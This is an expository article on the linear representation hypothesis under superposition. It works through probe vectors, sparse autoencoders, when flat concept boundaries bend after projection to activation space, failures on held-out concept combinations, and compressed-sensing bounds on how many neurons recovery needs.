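# The Linear Representation Hypothesis under Superposition: When a Linear Concept Becomes Nonlinear in Activation Space

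## What the hypothesis claims and what superposition adds

At each layer, a neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a list of numbers. The linear representation hypothesis holds that this list is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each property of the input that the network encodes. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks, relies heavily on this hypothesis because many of its tools for reading or changing a network's internal state are linear operations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched Google Scholar for papers that use the phrase and found 2 new ones in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The papers do not all use the phrase to mean the same thing, and the differences start to matter when a network stores more properties than a layer's list has numbers.

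### Activations, concepts and directions

A layer's *activations* are the numbers it produces for one input. If the layer has d neurons, the activations form a point y with d coordinates in the *activation space*. A *concept* (also called a feature, latent variable or factor) is a property of the input with a numerical value. For example, the concept "the text is about dogs" has the value 0 for a text that has nothing to do with dogs. If each of m concepts has its own axis, the input is a point z with m coordinates in the *concept space*. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), the value of a concept depends only on the text, not on any model, so one can ask how well a given model stores it.

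The hypothesis links the two spaces by a matrix:

y = Wz

The *projection matrix* W has d rows and m columns. Column i is the *representation vector* of concept i, the direction that this concept adds to the activations in proportion to its value. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that the step from concepts to activations is linear, but that the concepts themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input.

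Take a layer with two neurons and two concepts, dogs and French. Let dogs have the representation vector (1, 0) and French (0.6, 0.8). A French text with a dog value of 2 and a French value of 1 then has the activations

y = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

We recover the dog value by taking the dot product of y with a *probe vector* b, the direction along which we read the concept. Using the dogs' own representation vector, (1, 0), as the probe gives 2.6, which is 0.6 too high because the French direction has a component along the dog direction. This contribution from another active concept is called *interference*. The probe vector (1, −0.75) removes it. Its dot product with the dog direction is 1 and with the French direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the reading is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct value. A concept's probe vector can therefore differ from its representation vector, and the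 representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues stress that each probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the *other* concepts.

In a real network nobody knows W, so researchers find probe vectors by training. A *linear probe* is a linear regression or classifier fitted to labeled activations. For example, researchers collect the activations of many texts, label each text as about dogs or not, and choose b so that b·y predicts the label. The output of a binary classifier is yes when b·y exceeds a threshold. The points where b·y equals the threshold form its *linear decision boundary*, which is a line when d is 2, a plane when d is 3, and a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions in general.

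A probe needs labels, and therefore a concept that somebody thought of beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without them. It is a small network that trains on activations alone, in the form that Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, write as

f = σ(W_enc y + b_enc),  ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first formula is the encoder, which multiplies the activations by a matrix, adds a constant, and applies a function σ that leaves most entries of f at zero. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the few nonzero entries. Training penalises the squared distance between y and ŷ and, in many versions, also the number or size of the nonzero entries. The columns of W_dec form a *dictionary* of estimated representation vectors, and f is an estimate of the concept values. The decoder therefore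 has the same form as y = Wz, with learned quantities in place of the true ones.

### From word arithmetic to a formal account

Work on word vectors used the idea before it became popular. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) learned a vector for each word from large bodies of text and answered analogy questions by adding and subtracting these vectors. To find the word that relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big", they computed vector("biggest") − vector("big") + vector("small") and looked for the word with the nearest vector, which is "smallest" if the vectors are well trained. If this works for many adjectives, the difference between the superlative and the plain form is roughly the same vector each time, and that vector is a direction for the superlative concept.

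Their test had 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. In a comparison of architectures trained on the same data, skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions. The scoring was strict in counting synonyms of the right answer as mistakes, but lenient in excluding the question's own words from the search. A correct answer therefore shows that the right word was the closest of the remaining words to the vector sum, but not that the sum matched its vector exactly. In later results, GloVe, another set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on analogy tests but, according to Lee and colleagues, under 30% on a larger benchmark.

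The meaning of "linear" is less obvious for a language model, which computes a vector for a whole stretch of text. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in use. On the *subspace* reading, pairs that differ only in one concept all differ along one direction. On the *measurement* reading, a linear probe can predict the concept. On the *intervention* reading, adding a steering vector to the activations changes the concept without changing others. They derive the measurement and intervention readings from two versions of the subspace reading.

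The derivation begins at the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ, has a vector γ for every word of its vocabulary, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ). Suppose that the next word is either "king" or "queen". The normalising constant cancels, and the log odds of "queen" against "king" are

λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the difference for every male–female pair, including this one, is a positive multiple of one fixed direction, then the log odds for each pair are the dot product of λ with that direction, up to a positive factor. This direction in the space of output words is therefore a linear probe for contexts that requires no training.

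Steering uses a vector from the other space, which contains the context vectors λ. The contexts "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" differ in what they imply about the gender of the next word and, ideally, in nothing else. If the vectors λ of all such pairs differ along one common direction, adding that direction to λ raises the odds of the female word without changing the odds for any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as the language of the text. The steering vector has a positive dot product with the output direction for gender and a zero dot product with the output directions for those other concepts.

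The probing direction and the steering direction are generally different vectors, and we can make them coincide only by changing how we measure angles. Ordinary angles are arbitrary here, because we can apply any invertible matrix to the output vectors, undo the change on the context side, and have a model with exactly the same predictions. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product that makes independently variable concepts perpendicular, and estimate it from the covariance of the vocabulary's vectors. Under this "causal inner product", each concept has a single direction for both probing and steering.

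They tested this on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. For 26 of 27 concepts, the concept's word pairs lined up with a common direction better than random pairs did; the exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A French-to-Spanish direction computed only from word pairs separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages. When they added the male-to-female steering vector to the context "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

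This is good evidence for linear structure at the point where the model chooses a word. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the theorems cover only the last layer, so they don't support claims about the middle layers. The scheme also can't provide perfectly clean steering for every concept when more than d concepts can vary freely in a d-dimensional space. Clean steering requires each concept to have a steering vector whose product is positive with its own output direction and zero with all the others. The output directions must then be linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space has at most d independent directions.

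### Two claims under one name

The equation y = Wz describes how activations arise from concepts. Whether one can get the concepts back by dot products is a separate matter, and Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis accordingly. *Linear representation* is the claim that y = Wz. *Linear accessibility* is the claim that each concept i also has a probe vector b_i whose reading stays within a small error ε of the true value z_i, for every input in some chosen set. If w_j is the representation vector of concept j, the reading is

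b_i·y = z_1(b_i·w_1) + z_2(b_i·w_2) + … + z_m(b_i·w_m).

The term for concept i should be close to z_i. The other terms are interference, and accessibility requires their sum to stay small even when several of them have the same sign.

Researchers have used the same name for both claims. The 2025 paper on sparse autoencoders uses it only for the equation. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reserves it for concepts as directions and treats separability by a linear probe as a different notion of linearity. But the 2026 survey lists a "Measurement LRH", which says that a linear probe can measure the concept. Elhage and colleagues moved from one claim to the other within a sentence, writing that linear representations make features "linearly accessible" to the next layer. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers routinely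 overlook the distinction and take the hypothesis for the much stronger claim.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a reason why representation vectors and probe vectors are easy to confuse, which is that both are stored as arrays of d numbers. But they transform differently under a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A maps every activation y to Ay, a representation vector w becomes Aw, while a probe vector b must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to keep its readings unchanged. Converting one kind of vector into the other therefore requires choosing a geometry, such as the causal inner product. Successful steering along a direction thus doesn't prove that the same direction is a good probe, or the reverse.

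A failed linear probe is also ambiguous evidence about linearity, because it may have tested the wrong concept. The standard example is a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes on the same network for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99% at its fourth layer.

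### More concepts than dimensions

If m is at most d and the representation vectors are linearly independent, the gap between the two claims is harmless because every concept has an exact probe vector, as dogs and French did. *Superposition* means storing more concepts than there are activation dimensions (m > d), so exact probe vectors are no longer guaranteed for all concepts.

One reason to expect superposition is that text can be about far more people, places, topics and constructions than the few thousand dimensions in a typical layer of a language model. Garg and colleagues think that storing more concepts than there are neurons seems necessary, given how well the models perform. A space of d dimensions holds only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues, who demonstrated superposition in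 small trained networks, proposed that larger networks also use these nearly perpendicular directions, which lets them represent more concepts but causes some interference. The benefit outweighs the interference when each concept is rarely active, since concepts interfere only when they are active.

Once the example has a third concept, the activations no longer determine z. Let "the text is a question" have the representation vector (0, 1), so that m is 3 and d is still 2, and write z in the order dogs, French, question. A text that is in French but is neither about dogs nor a question has z = (0, 1, 0) and activations (0.6, 0.8). An English question about dogs with z = (0.6, 0, 0.8) has the same activations, as does every z of the form (0.6t, 1 − t, 0.8t) for any number t. There are two equations for three unknowns, so the system is *underdetermined*. The same happens for every W with more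 columns than rows, because some nonzero combination of concept values projects to zero, and adding it to z does not change y. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the projection to the flat shadow of a solid object.

*Sparsity* can restore a unique answer. Let k be the largest number of concepts active in any one input. If k is 1, the only admissible candidate of the form (0.6t, 1 − t, 0.8t) is the one with t = 0, so the text must be the French one. The general argument comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Suppose two different inputs z and z′, each with at most k active concepts, had the same activations. Then W(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If W maps no nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero, this is impossible, so y determines z. In the example, any two columns of W are linearly independent,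 so y determines z when k is 1. When k is 2, the difference can involve all three columns, which are linearly dependent, and the French text has the same activations as the question about dogs.

Even when an activation uniquely determines the concept values, a linear probe may not be able to recover them. With k still at 1, a probe vector that reads the dog value exactly must give 1 at (1, 0), a pure dog text, and 0 at (0, 1), a pure question. Only (1, 0) meets both conditions, but it gives 0.6 on a pure French text, where the dog value is 0. With concept values between −1 and 1, the probe vector with the smallest worst-case error is (0.75, −0.25), which is off by up to 0.25. Checking first which of the three concept directions y lies along makes it possible to read the value without error, but that check is not a linear function of y. Here linear representation holds exactly and the activations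 contain all the information, but linear accessibility fails for any tolerance below 0.25. Linear accessibility also requires more neurons, and Garg and colleagues work out how many more.

The general form of the check is *per-sample sparse inference*, which solves an optimisation problem afresh for each activation. A common version looks for the z that minimises

½‖y − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute concept values and the number λ sets how strongly the method prefers few active concepts. The method needs W, or a good dictionary in its place. That is a second unknown, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues keep it apart from the first: one can ask whether y determines z once W is known, and one can ask whether activations alone suffice to learn W. An SAE has to handle both, and its encoder gets only a single pass at each input, with weights that it learned from other inputs.

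Trained readouts, such as probes and encoders, can also fail on new combinations of concepts. Suppose the training texts include French texts about dogs and French questions, but no questions about dogs. The concepts "dogs" and "question" then form a *held-out combination*, a set of concepts that were never active together in training, though each was active alone or with others. The readout can go wrong on this combination because it can fit the training texts by relying on which concepts happened to occur together.

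One of the simplest questions about a concept is whether its value, say the dog value, is above 0.5. In concept space, the answer changes at the flat surface where the dog coordinate equals 0.5, regardless of the other coordinates. W then compresses the whole space into fewer dimensions. In activation space, the boundary could still be flat, it could be curved, or the two sides could overlap.

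## The geometry: when a flat boundary stays flat after projection

Whether the boundary stays flat depends on the projection matrix W, the label, and which inputs occur. The easiest case to analyse is when every point z of the concept space can occur, because then only W and the label matter.

### When every input can occur

A flat boundary in concept space comes from a linear score. One picks a list c of m weights and labels an input positive when c·z exceeds a threshold. For the label "the dog value is above 0.5", c has a 1 for dogs and a 0 for every other concept, and the threshold is 0.5. The boundary stays flat in activation space if some probe vector b gives the same score, so that b·y = c·z for every z. Since y = Wz,

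b·y = b·(Wz) = (Wᵀb)·z,

where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. The two scores agree for every z exactly when c = Wᵀb. The vectors of the form Wᵀb are the weighted sums of the rows of W, and together they make up the *row space* of W. A linear score therefore survives the projection if and only if its weights lie in the row space.

If W is *injective*, meaning that different inputs z always have different activations, the row space is the whole concept space and a linear probe can recover every linear score from the activations. The probe vector for the score cᵀz is b = W(WᵀW)⁻¹c. For dogs and French, this gives the probe (1, −0.75) from the earlier example. Barin-Pacela and colleagues draw this case with two spaces of equal dimension, where the boundary turns but stays flat.

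W can't be injective if m exceeds d. Its row space has at most d dimensions, and because the m single-concept scores are linearly independent, at most d of them can lie in it. A score lies in the row space exactly when it is unaffected by every change n in the concept values that leaves the activations the same (Wn = 0). Concept i therefore has an exact probe only if its representation vector is not a weighted sum of the others. In the example with dogs, French and questions, the changes that leave the activations the same are the multiples of (0.6, −1, 0.8). They alter all three values, so none of the concepts has an exact probe. If French and question had shared the vector (0, 1), the probe (1, 0) would give the dog value exactly, but the activations would contain only the sum of the other two values.

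When c lies outside the row space, a nonlinear readout doesn't help either. Some change n to z alters the score but leaves y the same, so adding a multiple of n to z can give the score any value without moving y. If every z can occur, each activation is therefore compatible with both labels. Under that condition, either the boundary stays flat or no activation determines the label, so projection never produces a curved boundary.

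A linear probe may still give an approximate reading. If the concepts are uncorrelated, the shares of their variance explained by linear regression on y (their R² values) add up to at most d. This is because, with every concept scaled to unit variance, the share for concept i is the i-th diagonal entry of the orthogonal projection onto the row space, and these entries add up to the dimension of that space. With ten times as many concepts as neurons, the average share is at most 10%.

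A rare concept can have a low R² and still be detected accurately. Suppose a concept has the value 1 in one input out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest, so its variance is about 0.001. Interference with a typical size of 0.1 has a mean square of 0.01, ten times that variance, so R² is bound to be low. But if the interference is roughly bell-shaped, a threshold at 0.5 would still pick out the right inputs nearly every time, because a false alarm would require interference five times the typical size.

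### When only some inputs occur

Real inputs don't fill the concept space, and this can make a linear readout exact even when m exceeds d. Suppose that three concepts are the shares of a text written in English, French and German, so that z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 1, and that their representation vectors point in three directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2),  w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The first activation is y₁ = z₁ − (z₂ + z₃)/2. Since z₂ + z₃ = 1 − z₁, this equals (3z₁ − 1)/2. The English share z₁ is therefore (2y₁ + 1)/3, a linear function of the activations plus a constant. By symmetry, the other two shares also have exact linear probes. Three concepts fit into two dimensions because only two of them can vary freely.

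*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) treats the general case. If the covariance matrix of the concept values has rank at most d, a linear encoder and decoder can reconstruct every concept without error. Interference then grows with the value the probe is reading instead of disturbing it. Prieto and colleagues argue that real text comes close to this condition because a modest number of components captures much of its covariance. They also warn that the interference no longer lines up with the signal when the correlations in new data differ from those in training. In the language example, the input z = (0.6, 0, 0) breaks the rule about the sum, and the probe reads 0.73 instead of 0.6.

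Sparsity is a different kind of restriction because every concept can still vary freely. The row-space condition is too strict under sparsity, because a probe only needs a flat surface that separates the positives from the negatives among inputs that occur.

For any finite collection of inputs, a perfect linear probe exists exactly when the *convex hulls* of the positives' and negatives' activations have no point in common. The convex hull of a set of points contains the points and all their weighted averages. In a plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. If all the positives lie on one side of a flat surface, so do their averages. A surface that separates the two classes therefore also separates their hulls, so the hulls can't share a point. Conversely, if two convex sets don't overlap, a flat surface separates them. This is the hyperplane separation theorem, which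 Chan (2020) gives in lecture notes on linear classifiers.

One can also apply this test in concept space, because W maps averages to averages. The hulls overlap in activation space when some average p of positive inputs and some average q of negative inputs satisfy Wp = Wq. This gives an exact description of the three possible outcomes:

- *Flat*: no average of positives has the same activations as an average of negatives. A linear probe suffices.
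- *Bent but recoverable*: some averages coincide, but no single positive input has the same activations as a single negative one. A nonlinear readout can be perfect and a linear one can't.
- *Lost*: a positive and a negative input have the same activations. No readout can be right on both.

A flat boundary can bend after projection only if the set of inputs has gaps. Suppose the inputs form a convex set, such as all z with values between 0 and 1. A flat boundary cuts this set into two convex pieces, and both stay convex after projection, by a rule in eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Convex Sets*. If the projected pieces are disjoint, a flat surface separates them, except perhaps for points exactly on it. If they overlap, the label can't be recovered for some inputs. Sparse inputs don't form a convex set, because the average of a pure dog text and a pure French text has two active concepts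 instead of one. A linear probe that gives two inputs the same label must also give that label to their average, even though such averages never occur, whereas a nonlinear readout need not.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

All three outcomes appear in one small example. Keep the vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ from above, drop the rule about the sum, and let each concept take any value from 0 to 1. The label is "z₁ is above 0.5". No paper supplies the numbers for this example; they follow from y = Wz by the calculations given here. Written out, the activations are

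y₁ = z₁ − (z₂ + z₃)/2,  y₂ = (√3/2)(z₂ − z₃).

The three vectors add up to zero, so raising all three values by the same amount, a change in the direction (1, 1, 1), leaves y unchanged. The row space consists of the scores whose weights add up to zero. It contains z₁ − z₂, for example, but no single-concept score.

When one concept is active, the activations lie on three spokes from the origin along w₁, w₂ and w₃. On the first spoke y₁ equals z₁, and on the other two it is zero or negative. The line y₁ = 0.5 separates the classes perfectly, so the boundary is flat. Reading the *value* of z₁ is harder. A linear probe without a constant term has a worst-case error of at least 1/3. The probe vector (2/3, 0) attains this bound.

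**Two active concepts.** The positive inputs (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1) have activations (0.1, 0.87) and (0.1, −0.87), whose midpoint is (0.1, 0). The negative input (0.1, 0, 0) has the same activation as this midpoint. Any line that leaves both positives on one side also leaves their midpoint there, so no linear probe classifies all three inputs correctly. In concept space, the average of the two positives is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), which exceeds the negative input by 0.5 in every coordinate, and W maps this difference to zero.

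The value of z₁ is nevertheless fully recoverable. If concepts 1 and 2 are active, then z₁ = y₁ + y₂/√3. If concepts 1 and 3 are active, then z₁ = y₁ − y₂/√3. The larger of these two expressions is y₁ + |y₂|/√3. When concepts 2 and 3 are active, it equals minus the smaller of their two values, which is never positive. One formula therefore covers every case:

z₁ = max(0, y₁ + |y₂|/√3).

The boundary, where this expression equals 0.5, consists of two straight pieces that meet at (0.5, 0), one parallel to w₂ and the other parallel to w₃. The negatives lie inside the 120-degree corner, and the positives fill the 240 degrees around it. The inputs with at most two active concepts are the three faces of the cube that meet at z = 0. Viewed along the cube's diagonal, as in an isometric drawing, these faces appear side by side as three diamonds that form a hexagon, so no two of these inputs project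 to the same point. Each diamond has its own linear formula for z₁, and the boundary bends where two diamonds meet.

The label is positive when at least one of two linear probes exceeds 0.5. One probe suits texts where concept 2 is the partner of concept 1, and the other suits texts where concept 3 is. A single artificial neuron, which applies an activation function to b·y plus a constant, can't combine the two probes. Garg and colleagues show that if the activation function is increasing, a linear probe with a suitable threshold separates the same inputs as the neuron. A network with one hidden layer can combine them, since |y₂| is the sum of the positive parts of y₂ and −y₂. Garg and colleagues leave the capacity of such two-layer readouts as an open problem. The number of linear formulas can become very large, because with 1,000 concepts and three active at a time, any given concept has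 498,501 possible pairs of partners.

When all three concepts can be active at once, the label is no longer a function of the activations y. The inputs (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0, 0) both produce y = (0.4, 0), but only the first is positive. Any input (0.4 + s, s, s) with s between 0 and 0.6 produces this same y, and the label changes at s = 0.1. Some activations still determine the label. For example, y = (0.8, 0) requires z₁ to be at least 0.8, so the label must be positive.

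To see how much each outcome reduces accuracy, we assume that the active concepts have independent, uniformly distributed values and that every set of active concepts of the given size is equally likely.

| Active concepts | Best line | Accuracy of the best line | Accuracy of the best readout of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | y₁ = 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Two | y₁ = 0.25 | 91.7% | 100% |
| Three | y₁ = 0 | 83.3% | 83.3% |

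With two active concepts, the best line is wrong on one in eight of the texts where concept 1 is active and on none of the others, so its overall accuracy is 91.7%. A researcher might blame the errors on noisy labels, but a nonlinear readout would remove all of them. With three active concepts, the best guess for each activation is the more common label among the inputs that could have produced it, and this rule gives the straight line y₁ = 0. A nonlinear probe therefore does no better than a linear one. When the two kinds of probe perform equally well, the concept may be linearly readable, but it may also be partly lost.

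The bend also requires inputs close to the threshold. If the concepts take only the values 0 and 1, the line y₁ = 0.25 separates the classes when two concepts are active, because every positive has y₁ of at least 0.5 and every negative has y₁ of at most 0. With three active concepts, no boundary can separate the classes even for binary values, because (1, 1, 1) has the same activations as (0, 0, 0).

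The recovery with two active concepts works only because no value is negative. If two different inputs have the same activations, one exceeds the other by the same positive amount in all three coordinates. When values are non-negative, the larger input must therefore have three active concepts, so two inputs with at most two active concepts can't collide. This fails if values can be negative. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) have the same activations. The readout must also exclude negative values. The version of per-sample sparse inference given earlier penalises the sum of absolute values and allows both signs, so it returns (0, 0, −1), whose sum is 1, instead of the correct (1, 1, 0), whose sum is 2. It finds the correct input when restricted to non-negative values.

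The arrangement of the vectors matters just as much. With the vectors of dogs, French and questions, two different non-negative inputs can project to the same point once two concepts can be active, because the hidden change (0.6, −1, 0.8) has entries of both signs. The 120-degree arrangement is a favourable case, since the three entries of the hidden change all have the same sign only one time in four when the six entries of W are drawn independently from a normal distribution. *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ₁-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) gives a general criterion for recovering non-negative inputs, based on the shape of the body whose corners are the origin and the representation vectors.

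Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the same situation for sparse inputs with more concepts than dimensions, where the two classes land in separate regions with a nonlinear boundary between them. They attribute the failure of linear probes to collisions, where several z on opposite sides of the boundary map to one y. But a collision defeats every readout, as they note in a footnote, so collisions explain why a concept can't be recovered, not why its boundary becomes nonlinear. The boundary becomes nonlinear because *averages* of inputs from opposite sides collide. Their general recovery guarantee also doesn't apply to their three-concept picture, because it requires W to roughly preserve the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. With three concepts, two dimensions and k = 2, that includes every vector, and W maps some nonzero vectors to zero. Recovery in such a small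 case needs a further assumption, such as non-negative values.

### A combination missing from training

So far the probe could use every kind of input in training. Suppose now that the training texts contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. This is the split that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use to illustrate a held-out combination. In the 120-degree example, consider the probe that outputs yes when

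y₁ + y₂/√3 > 0.5.

On texts with concepts 1 and 2, the left-hand side is z₁. On texts with concepts 2 and 3, it is −z₃, which never reaches the threshold, so the probe classifies every training text correctly. On the held-out texts, however, the left-hand side is z₁ − z₃, so the probe outputs yes only if z₁ exceeds z₃ by more than 0.5. With independent, uniform values, this happens in 12.5% of the texts, but half of them are positive. The probe is therefore right on 62.5% of the held-out texts, with no false positives, but it misses 75% of the positives.

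More training texts of the same kind wouldn't help. They would fill both sides of the segment from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.87) more densely, and in the limit only the line through these two points would classify them all correctly. Training selects the linear formula for z₁ that holds for texts with concept 2, but the test texts follow the formula for concept 3. If the concepts were binary, many lines would separate the training texts perfectly, and some of them, such as y₁ = 0.25, would also be right on the held-out pair.

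The probe's vector (1, 1/√3) has a dot product of 1 with w₁ and 0 with w₂, so it responds to concept 1 and not to concept 2. Its dot product with w₃ is −1, so concept 3 lowers the score. This did no harm in training, because concept 3 occurred only in texts that were already negative, but it causes an error when concepts 1 and 3 occur together. This error differs from the shortcut that Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe as the danger, in which a classifier can track concept 2 instead of concept 1 because concept 1 always occurs with concept 2 in training.

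Their drawing of linear probes for all three concepts matches the example. The probes for z₁ and z₃ fit the training data well but fail on the held-out pair, while the probe for z₂ does poorly even in training. The z₂ probe does poorly because concept 2 occurs with both of the other concepts in training, so its boundary runs through two diamonds and bends where they meet. If both pairs are equally common, the best line for "z₂ is above 0.5" is right on only 87.5% of the training texts. For z₁ and z₃, the training texts cover only one straight piece of each boundary, so each boundary looks flat until the missing pair appears.

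Replacing the line with a flexible curve doesn't solve this problem, because the held-out pair's activations all lie in the diamond between w₁ and w₃, where there are no training texts with two active concepts. A nonlinear classifier can take any shape there without making a training error. The correct formula for z₁ comes from knowing W and the limit on the number of active concepts, and it applies to the new pair without any labels from that pair. In another drawing with three concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues show an SAE failing to reconstruct the held-out pair's plane even with full supervision, while sparse coding recovers all three concepts up to scale. Their larger synthetic experiments, with up to 10,000 concepts, also hold out combinations.

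*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) names the geometric remedy, orthogonality, in its title. If the representation vectors are orthogonal, projecting onto one concept's vector reads that concept without interference from the others, whichever of them occur together. Linear independence would also be enough, as with dogs and French, but neither is possible under superposition. At best, a network can keep the overlaps between vectors small enough that interference rarely pushes a reading across the threshold.

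### Inferring linear representation from a flat boundary

So far we have assumed y = Wz and asked whether a linear probe works. Researchers usually argue in the other direction, from a successful probe to a claim about how the network represents a concept. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this inference is weak even without superposition. If a layer computes enough different nonlinear functions of its input, even random ones, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth property of the input.

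Kutluozen and colleagues demonstrated this with only two concepts, each with values between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 cosine functions with random frequencies turned the two values into an input for a small network. From about 100 neurons onwards, a linear probe recovered both values almost perfectly, whether the network was untrained, with random weights, or trained to make the values linearly readable. To tell the two networks apart, they reversed the regression and predicted the activations from the concept values. At 1,024 neurons, the concepts explained 99% of the variance in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without the penalty, and about 20% in the random network. The activations lay on a flat sheet in the first network and on a curved one in the random network, but the random network's activation space had so many dimensions that a linear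 probe could still recover the two values.

Linear accessibility and linear representation therefore don't imply each other. Under superposition, though, the reversed regression can score low even when the representation is exactly linear. Suppose that y = Wz holds exactly for 100 uncorrelated concepts of equal variance with representation vectors of equal length. Each concept then accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, so a researcher who knows two of them can explain only 2%. The regression doesn't show whether the rest comes from the other 98 concepts or from curvature. Kutluozen and colleagues allow for this by limiting their conclusions to a specified set of concepts. A low score shows that those concepts don't dominate the activations, but not whether the activations are a weighted sum of concept directions.

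They also propose training a probe under one condition and testing it under another, for example on the same scenes drawn in a different visual style. In their simulation, the random network did worse than the trained ones on such a test at small and moderate widths but nearly matched them at large widths, so passing the test is not conclusive either. Changing the style may also be the wrong test for a concept in superposition. The probe in the 120-degree example would pass any test in which concepts 1 and 3 never occur together.

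## Worst-case proofs: how many dimensions a linear readout needs

With three concepts and two neurons, we can check every input by hand. For a realistic layer, we need to know how large d must be, given m and k, for some readout to be correct on every input with at most k active concepts. The answer depends on whether the readout has to be linear. Mathematicians solved the problem for unrestricted readouts in the 2000s, for a different purpose.

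### Recovery with a nonlinear readout

Compressed sensing is a theory of how to reconstruct a signal, such as an image with m pixels, from far fewer than m measurements. The image is a point with m coordinates, and each measurement is a weighted sum of them. Donoho showed in *Compressed Sensing* that for certain natural classes of images, the number of measurements only has to grow like m^(1/4) log^(5/2) m. Candes and Tao proved in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (2004) that a small number of random measurements gives very accurate reconstructions of sparse or nearly sparse signals. In a neural network, the neurons correspond to the measurements and the concept values z correspond to the image.

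Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced the condition on W that much of this theory relies on, the *restricted isometry property*. W has this property of order s, with constant δ_s below 1, if

(1 − δ_s)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖v‖²

for every v with at most s nonzero entries, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Such a W can still map vectors with many nonzero entries to zero, but it roughly preserves the lengths of sparse ones. Order 2k matters because two inputs with k active concepts each can differ in up to 2k coordinates. The activations of two such inputs z and z′ are then at least √(1 − δ_2k)·‖z − z′‖ apart. They can't coincide, and if δ_2k is small, a little noise can't confuse them either.

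Keeping the activations distinct takes very few neurons. If W has random, normally distributed entries, any 2k columns are almost surely linearly independent once d reaches 2k. So 200 neurons would be enough for 100 active concepts, however many concepts there are in total. But some inputs would have almost identical activations, and recovering an input from its activations could mean trying every set of 100 concepts. With a million concepts, there are about 10⁴⁴² such sets. Candes and Tao point out that finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every W.

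The practical alternative is to choose the z′ with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those satisfying Wz′ = y. This minimization is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Candes and Tao proved that it returns the true z for every k-sparse input if W satisfies a somewhat stricter condition than δ_2k < 1. *Sparse Recovery by Non-convex Optimization* (2008) lists two sufficient conditions, δ_3k < 1/3 and δ_2k < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

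The proof constructs a vector u in activation space for each set of active concepts and their signs. The dot product of u with an active concept's representation vector is 1 if the concept's value is positive and −1 if it is negative. With every other representation vector, the dot product lies strictly between −1 and 1. If z′ has the same activations as z, then

|z₁| + … + |z_m| = u·Wz = u·Wz′ ≤ |z′₁| + … + |z′_m|.

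The inequality is strict if z′ has an active concept that z lacks. If z′ has no such concept, it must equal z, because the representation vectors of z's active concepts are linearly independent. The true z therefore has the smallest sum.

In the example with dogs, French and questions, each concept's own representation vector can serve as u when only that concept is active. For French, u is (0.6, 0.8), and its dot products with the three representation vectors are 0.6, 1 and 0.8. So the method reads every one-concept text without error, whereas the best linear probe for dogs is off by up to 0.25. This works even though δ₂ is 0.8, well above 0.41, so the published conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

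The vector u resembles a probe vector but has to meet much weaker conditions. It can change with the set of active concepts, and its inner products with the inactive concepts' representation vectors only have to stay below 1 in absolute value. A probe vector has to work for every input, and its inner products with the other representation vectors have to be so small that any k of them add up to less than the permitted error. Donoho and Tanner (2006) call the reconstruction "highly non-linear".

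A suitable W exists with d of order k log(m/k). The probability that a random W badly distorts lengths on a given set of 2k concepts falls exponentially as d grows. For W to succeed on all such sets at once, d must grow with the logarithm of the number of sets, which is of order k log(m/k).

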